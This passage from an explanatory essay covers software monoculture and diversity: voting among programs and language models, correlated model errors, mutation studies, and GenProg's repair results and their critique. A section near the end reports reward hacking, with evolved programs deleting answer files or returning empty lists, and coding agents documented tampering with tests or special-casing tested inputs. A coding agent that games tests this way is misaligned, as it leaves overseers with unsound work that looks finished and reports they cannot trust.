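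The loss varies widely. In the NASA-led study, voting did about half as well as it would have if the programs had failed independently, while for the coding agents it fell short by a factor of nearly 300. Ron and colleagues still call their result the strongest evidence to date that the technique is useful with agents. That seems generous, because one bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. Voting removed the errors peculiar to that program but left 419 inputs on which many programs failed together, mainly because they took the same shortcut in geometry, drawing the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

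Counting majority failures may be too harsh on a system like RDDR. One critic objected that voting gives a wrong answer only if the failing versions make the same error, and otherwise gives no answer. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure, since by the critic's standard a program that always stopped would be perfectly reliable. Who is right depends on whether stopping is safe. On Swedish railways, disagreement between two programs turned the signals red, and on the Airbus A310 it disconnected the slat and flap control, leaving the aircraft to land using backup procedures. A website can similarly refuse to hand over a customer's records when its versions disagree. The rates in the table are the right measure for software that has to keep acting.

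### The case for uniformity

Uniform systems work together more easily, and one patch can repair them all. The National Research Council mentioned the first advantage in a 2005 discussion of the monoculture metaphor, but declined to say whether the metaphor was accurate. It suggested that computers running the same operating system might already differ enough in configuration and use to prevent system-wide problems.

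Forrest and her coauthors had a good answer to concerns about compatibility and maintenance when diversity comes from random memory layouts. These layouts don't change files, commands or network messages, so machines that differ internally can still work together, and the vendor still writes only one patch. This answer does not apply to rival products, which need separate maintenance and may have different features.

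Dividing a market between rival products may not reduce average exposure. Suppose one program runs on every machine and has two serious flaws a year. If two programs with the same number of flaws each ran on half the machines, there would be four flaws a year, each exposing half as many machines, and the average machine would still face two. Dividing the market does reduce the largest number of machines that one flaw can expose. This matters most when damage grows faster than the number of machines hit, as it does when hospitals and their suppliers all stop at once. Diversity may also discourage attackers, because the work of writing an attack gets them fewer victims.

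The variety of machines on the early internet limited the spread of the Morris worm in November 1988. According to a 1989 analysis cited by Forrest and colleagues, only a few types of machine were vulnerable to it. The other types escaped, though they may have had just as many flaws of their own.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

People who use AI models often ask a second model to check the first, or let several vote. This is a form of N-version programming, and it depends on the models making different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which describes the risk of shared mistakes as monoculture, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among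 the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, since some wrong answers are widely appealing. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, estimating from other models how often two wrong answers to each question should match. This helps to identify pairs of models that are unusually alike. But if every model has the same misconception, the baseline already includes the resulting agreement, so the method is less suited to measuring a monoculture across all models.

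Voting corrects fewer errors when models share them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, yet a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Part of that shortfall may come from giving weaker models an equal vote.

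Forecasts show the effect of correlated errors more directly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts leaves (1 + 2r)/3 of the error variance of a single forecast, where r is the correlation between their errors. At 0.77 that is 85%, so adding two models removes only 15% of the variance. At 0.2, which is within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites for people, averaging would remove 53%. This comparison is approximate because the human range comes from other research.

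The results for code are slightly better. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt barely changed which tests the programs failed. A team that wants a real second opinion therefore needs a different model, and should measure how often the two models fail together on the kind of task it works on.

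It is less clear whether better models will be more or less alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two groups measured different things, since Kim's group asked whether models give the same wrong answer when both fail, and Nogueira's asked whether they fail on the same tests more often than chance would predict. Failures in the code study overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, where an independent check would be most useful to a programmer.

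## Experiments that mutate and repair programs

Part of Forrest's evidence that software resembles biology is that many random changes to a program have no observable effect. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012), which she co-wrote, measures this. It calls a mutation neutral if the changed program still compiles and passes its test suite, and defines a program's mutational robustness as the fraction of its random mutations that are neutral.

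### How much random change a program tolerates

The study covered 22 programs with over 150,000 lines of code. Fourteen were working software, such as the search tool grep and the database redis; four came from a collection used in research on testing; and four were short sorting programs. Each mutation copied a randomly chosen piece of code to another place, deleted a piece or swapped two, so none introduced new code. The researchers mutated both source code and assembly code, the low-level instructions a compiler produces. They changed only code that the tests actually run, because a change anywhere else would look neutral. They counted variants that compiled to the same instructions only once.

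On average 36.8% of mutations were neutral, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. One reason is that there are many ways to write a correct program. Quicksort, for example, splits a list in two and sorts each part separately. A mutation that reverses the order of these two sorts changes the steps the computer takes but not the sorted list.

If each mutation independently had a 36.8% chance of leaving a program able to pass its tests, a program with five mutations would pass only about 0.7% of the time (0.368⁵). A search that made several untested changes at once would therefore nearly always break the program.

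A program is much more likely to pass its tests after many mutations if researchers first test each mutation alone and keep only the neutral ones. In *Multiplicative Weights Algorithms for Parallel Automated Software Repair*, Renzullo, Weimer and Forrest (2021) applied 80 such mutations at once to the compression program gzip, and over half of the resulting programs still passed. In *Evolving Software*, Renzullo, Weimer and Forrest (2023) tried all 41,344 possible mutations of units, a small program that converts measurements, and found that 14,726 of them, or 35.6%, were neutral. When they combined 190 of these at random, half of the variants still passed. If 190 untested mutations acted independently, the chance of passing would be about 10⁻⁸⁵.

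Screening removes mutations that are harmful on their own, so any remaining harm comes from interactions between mutations. For instance, two checks in a program may catch the same error, so that deleting either one is safe but deleting both is not. Such harmful interactions seem to be rare. Half of the variants still work after 190 mutations, which means that each added mutation breaks a working variant only about 0.4% of the time.

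This makes it possible to search for repairs by applying many mutations at once, up to a point. If every neutral mutation has the same small chance of fixing a bug, n of them together have about n times that chance, but the program also has to keep working with all of them, which has a probability of about e^(−bn). The success rate is therefore roughly proportional to n·e^(−bn), which is highest at n = 1/b. For the program units, b is ln 2/190, or 0.00365, so the best number should be about 274 mutations, with a success rate about 100 times that of a single mutation. Renzullo and colleagues observed the peak at 271 mutations, with a gain of 99.5 times. The gain was smaller for other programs. It averaged 42 times for seven bugs in C programs and 7 times for ten in Java programs, and for four of the Java bugs it was best to try one mutation at a time.

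### Whether "neutral" only means "not tested"

The obvious objection is that these mutations break the programs in ways the tests don't detect. Restricting mutations to code that the tests run doesn't answer this objection, because a test can run a line without checking its result. For tiff, an image-processing program with ten tests, 90.4% of assembly mutations were neutral, which seems to reflect the tests much more than the program.

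Schulte and colleagues therefore compared programs with tests of different quality. On average, 26.7% of mutations were neutral in the sorting programs, whose tests covered every instruction, and 29.8% in the research programs, which had more than 1,600 tests each. In the working software, where the tests varied widely in quality, the average was 43.7%. The researchers considered this difference small, but if weak tests explain all of the gap between the sorting programs and the working software, about two-fifths of the neutral mutations in the working software would not really be harmless. Even then, about one in four of all mutations to that software would be harmless.

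They also inspected 35 neutral variants of bubble sort, another sorting method, by hand. All 35 sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, and ten only in internal values that never affected the result. At least 29 behaved differently from the original in some way, so these were mostly new versions of the program rather than the same program written differently. This is good evidence for a 34-line program whose purpose fits in a sentence. Nobody can check a web server's neutral variants as thoroughly, because there is no complete statement of what the server should do.

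Differences that the tests don't detect can also be useful. The researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program, without using any test that revealed the bugs. For 12 of the 55 bugs, at least one variant happened to avoid the bug. In 88% of these accidental repairs, the mutation was more than five lines away from the bug, so it worked around the fault instead of correcting it. But a neutral mutation can also add a bug that the tests don't detect.

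### How GenProg searches for a repair

GenProg, the repair program that Forrest developed with Westley Weimer, Claire Le Goues and others, looks for such changes deliberately. It needs the source code of a C program, some tests that the program passes, which represent behaviour to keep, and at least one that it fails, which represents the bug. The version from 2012 works as follows:

1. It locates the likely fault by recording which statements each test runs. Statements that run only in failing tests get a weight of 1, those that run in both kinds of test get 0.1, and those that no test runs get 0.
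2. It creates 40 candidate patches, each with one random edit at a place chosen by weight. An edit deletes a statement, inserts another before it or replaces it. All inserted code comes from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it correctly in another.
3. It scores each candidate by the tests passed, counting the originally failing tests double. To save time it uses all the failing tests but only a random tenth of the others, and runs the full suite only on candidates with the highest possible score.
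4. It selects parents from among the better-scoring candidates, combines the edits of each pair at random, mutates the results and scores them again.
5. It stops when a candidate passes every test, or after ten generations or 12 hours.

In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) tested GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code. Developers had considered each bug important enough to fix by hand. The researchers reported that GenProg repaired 55 of them, or 52%, in an average of 96 minutes each. Renting the computers cost $403 in total, or $7.32 per repair, including failed attempts.

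One GenProg patch closely matched the developers' own fix for a Python bug that made the year "70" come out wrongly in some cases. The developers removed 17 lines of special processing and the table those lines used. GenProg removed the same 17 lines but left the unused table behind. However, the researchers had not inspected all 318 distinct patches that GenProg produced, and they left a study of patch quality for later.

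### How many of the repairs were correct

Three years later Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the 105 bugs. By that count, each correct repair cost at least $200 in computing.

For 37 of the 55 reported repairs, no patch gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error, so a program could print the wrong answer, or none, and pass. The other 18 bugs had patches that gave the right output on those inputs, but for 16 of them the patches were still wrong. Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the fault in every patch they rejected, so their count is hard to dispute.

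Of the 110 patches that properly passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, and some of these deletions removed features that users wanted or opened new security holes. The critics built Kali, a system that can do almost nothing except delete code, and it did slightly better than GenProg.

They also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and additional tests that exposed the bad patches. It then found no patches for those bugs. The better tests ruled out bad patches but did not lead the search to correct ones, in many cases probably because GenProg could not construct a correct patch. Another system could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have constructed only three of those.

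The reanalysis also weakens the analogy with biological evolution. Most of the bugs had just one failing test, so a partial repair scored no better than no repair, and selection had no partial progress to build on. A rival system that used random search reportedly found patches faster than GenProg. The experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence that programs can survive mutation than that selection can improve them.

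Forrest and her co-authors largely conceded the point about tests. On the web page for the University of Massachusetts' *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, the collections that grew out of this work, they thank Qi's group and accept that some of the test suites are too weak to support strong claims about correctness. They say they used the developers' own tests because they did not know enough to specify what each program should do. They single out the tests for the image library libtiff as particularly weak, and libtiff had supplied 17 of the 55 reported repairs. In 2017 they published a further note with results from other test scripts. Le Goues also co-wrote *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015), which criticises earlier evaluations for judging patches by the same tests that had guided the repair.

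In later work, Forrest counts correct repairs separately. Renzullo and colleagues tested MWRepair, which applies many neutral mutations at once, on 357 bugs in Java programs and compared it with two Java versions of GenProg. The table shows their results beside those of Qi's group.

| System | Bugs | Patched so that all tests pass | Correctly repaired | Correct share of patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
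| GenProg (C) | 105 | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| Kali (C) | 105 | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| jGenProg (Java) | 357 | 21 | 6 | 29% |
| GenProg-A (Java) | 357 | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| MWRepair (Java) | 357 | 54 | 16 | 30% |

The Java figures may slightly understate how many patches are correct, because they generally count a patch as correct only if it does the same as the human repair. MWRepair repaired more bugs than either version of GenProg, including one that needed changes in two places and that no other published system had repaired. Its better search found more programs that passed the tests, but about seven in ten of them were still wrong, which is no better than jGenProg's rate.

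### Passing the test without doing the job

GenProg accepts any change that passes the tests, so deleting a feature counts as a repair if no test uses the feature. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes that Forrest co-wrote, describes more extreme cases from program repair. In one, researchers trying to fix a faulty sorting program scored each candidate by whether the numbers it returned were in order. The winning candidate always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another, the scoring program compared each candidate's output with files containing the right answers. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then received full marks.

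In these searches, only the score represented what the researchers wanted. They could fix each case by changing the score or forbidding the behaviour, but only after somebody had looked at the winning program and seen that it was useless. A patch that removes one security check from a million lines of code is harder to spot than the empty list was.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems that developers train or select by automatic tests, although GenProg's developers were writing about program repair. Unlike GenProg, a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing and code, so it can often work out what a test is for. Even so, researchers have documented coding agents that tampered with the tests, or wrote special cases for the tested inputs, instead of solving the problem. The only remedy with GenProg was to close loopholes in the tests, but people who train language models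 can also try to make the model less likely to use them.

### Repair with language models

Language models have largely replaced random mutation as the source of candidate patches. By 2026 a coding agent could read a bug report, find the relevant code, write a patch, run the tests and try again. The missing code no longer had to exist elsewhere in the program, which removed the limit that Qi's group found in GenProg's search.

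The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested such systems on security flaws. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help on widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. That is about 20 times GenProg's cost per reported repair, but the competition's systems had to find the flaws themselves, while GenProg started with a test that exposed the bug and, according to Qi and colleagues, with a person naming the file to change.

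The organisers judged a patch by whether it stopped the attack and left the program passing its functional tests. This is a stricter standard than a script that ignores the output, but a patch that removes an untested feature could still meet it.

Some researchers keep the evolutionary loop but replace random mutation with a language model, which raises the question of whether the model supplies enough variety. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) started with a small program in a simple language for steering an agent around a grid. They asked a model to mutate the program, then to mutate each result, for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, so any loss of variety had to come from the mutations and not from selection. They counted both distinct programs and distinct structures, meaning programs with their actions, directions and conditions blanked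 out.

Across 50 differently worded prompts, a typical run with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite visited about ten structures in 300 steps, compared with about 143 for conventional random mutation. In 87% of the model's runs, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a structure that had already appeared, and some runs ended up alternating between two programs. The prompt's wording had a large and unpredictable effect. Runs averaged 1.7 structures when the prompt asked for "a small mutation" and 140, nearly as many as random mutation, when it asked for "exploratory modifications".

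Models differed just as much. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 301 programs and 225 structures, more than random mutation did. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt, so the ranking of models is uncertain. The models were also small or already dated by late 2026, and richer programming languages might give different results.

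Random mutation produces more variety than a language model, but nearly two-thirds of its changes break the program, so a model that proposes fewer forms may still propose more that work. The study did not run the programs, so it does not show which method would find more repairs. The model's narrower variety matters most when the right answer is unusual. If its first few ideas for a patch are all wrong, asking for a thousand more may mostly produce the same ideas with different details. Before starting a long search, a team can check for this with little computation by running a chain of mutations without selection, as Gurkan's group did.
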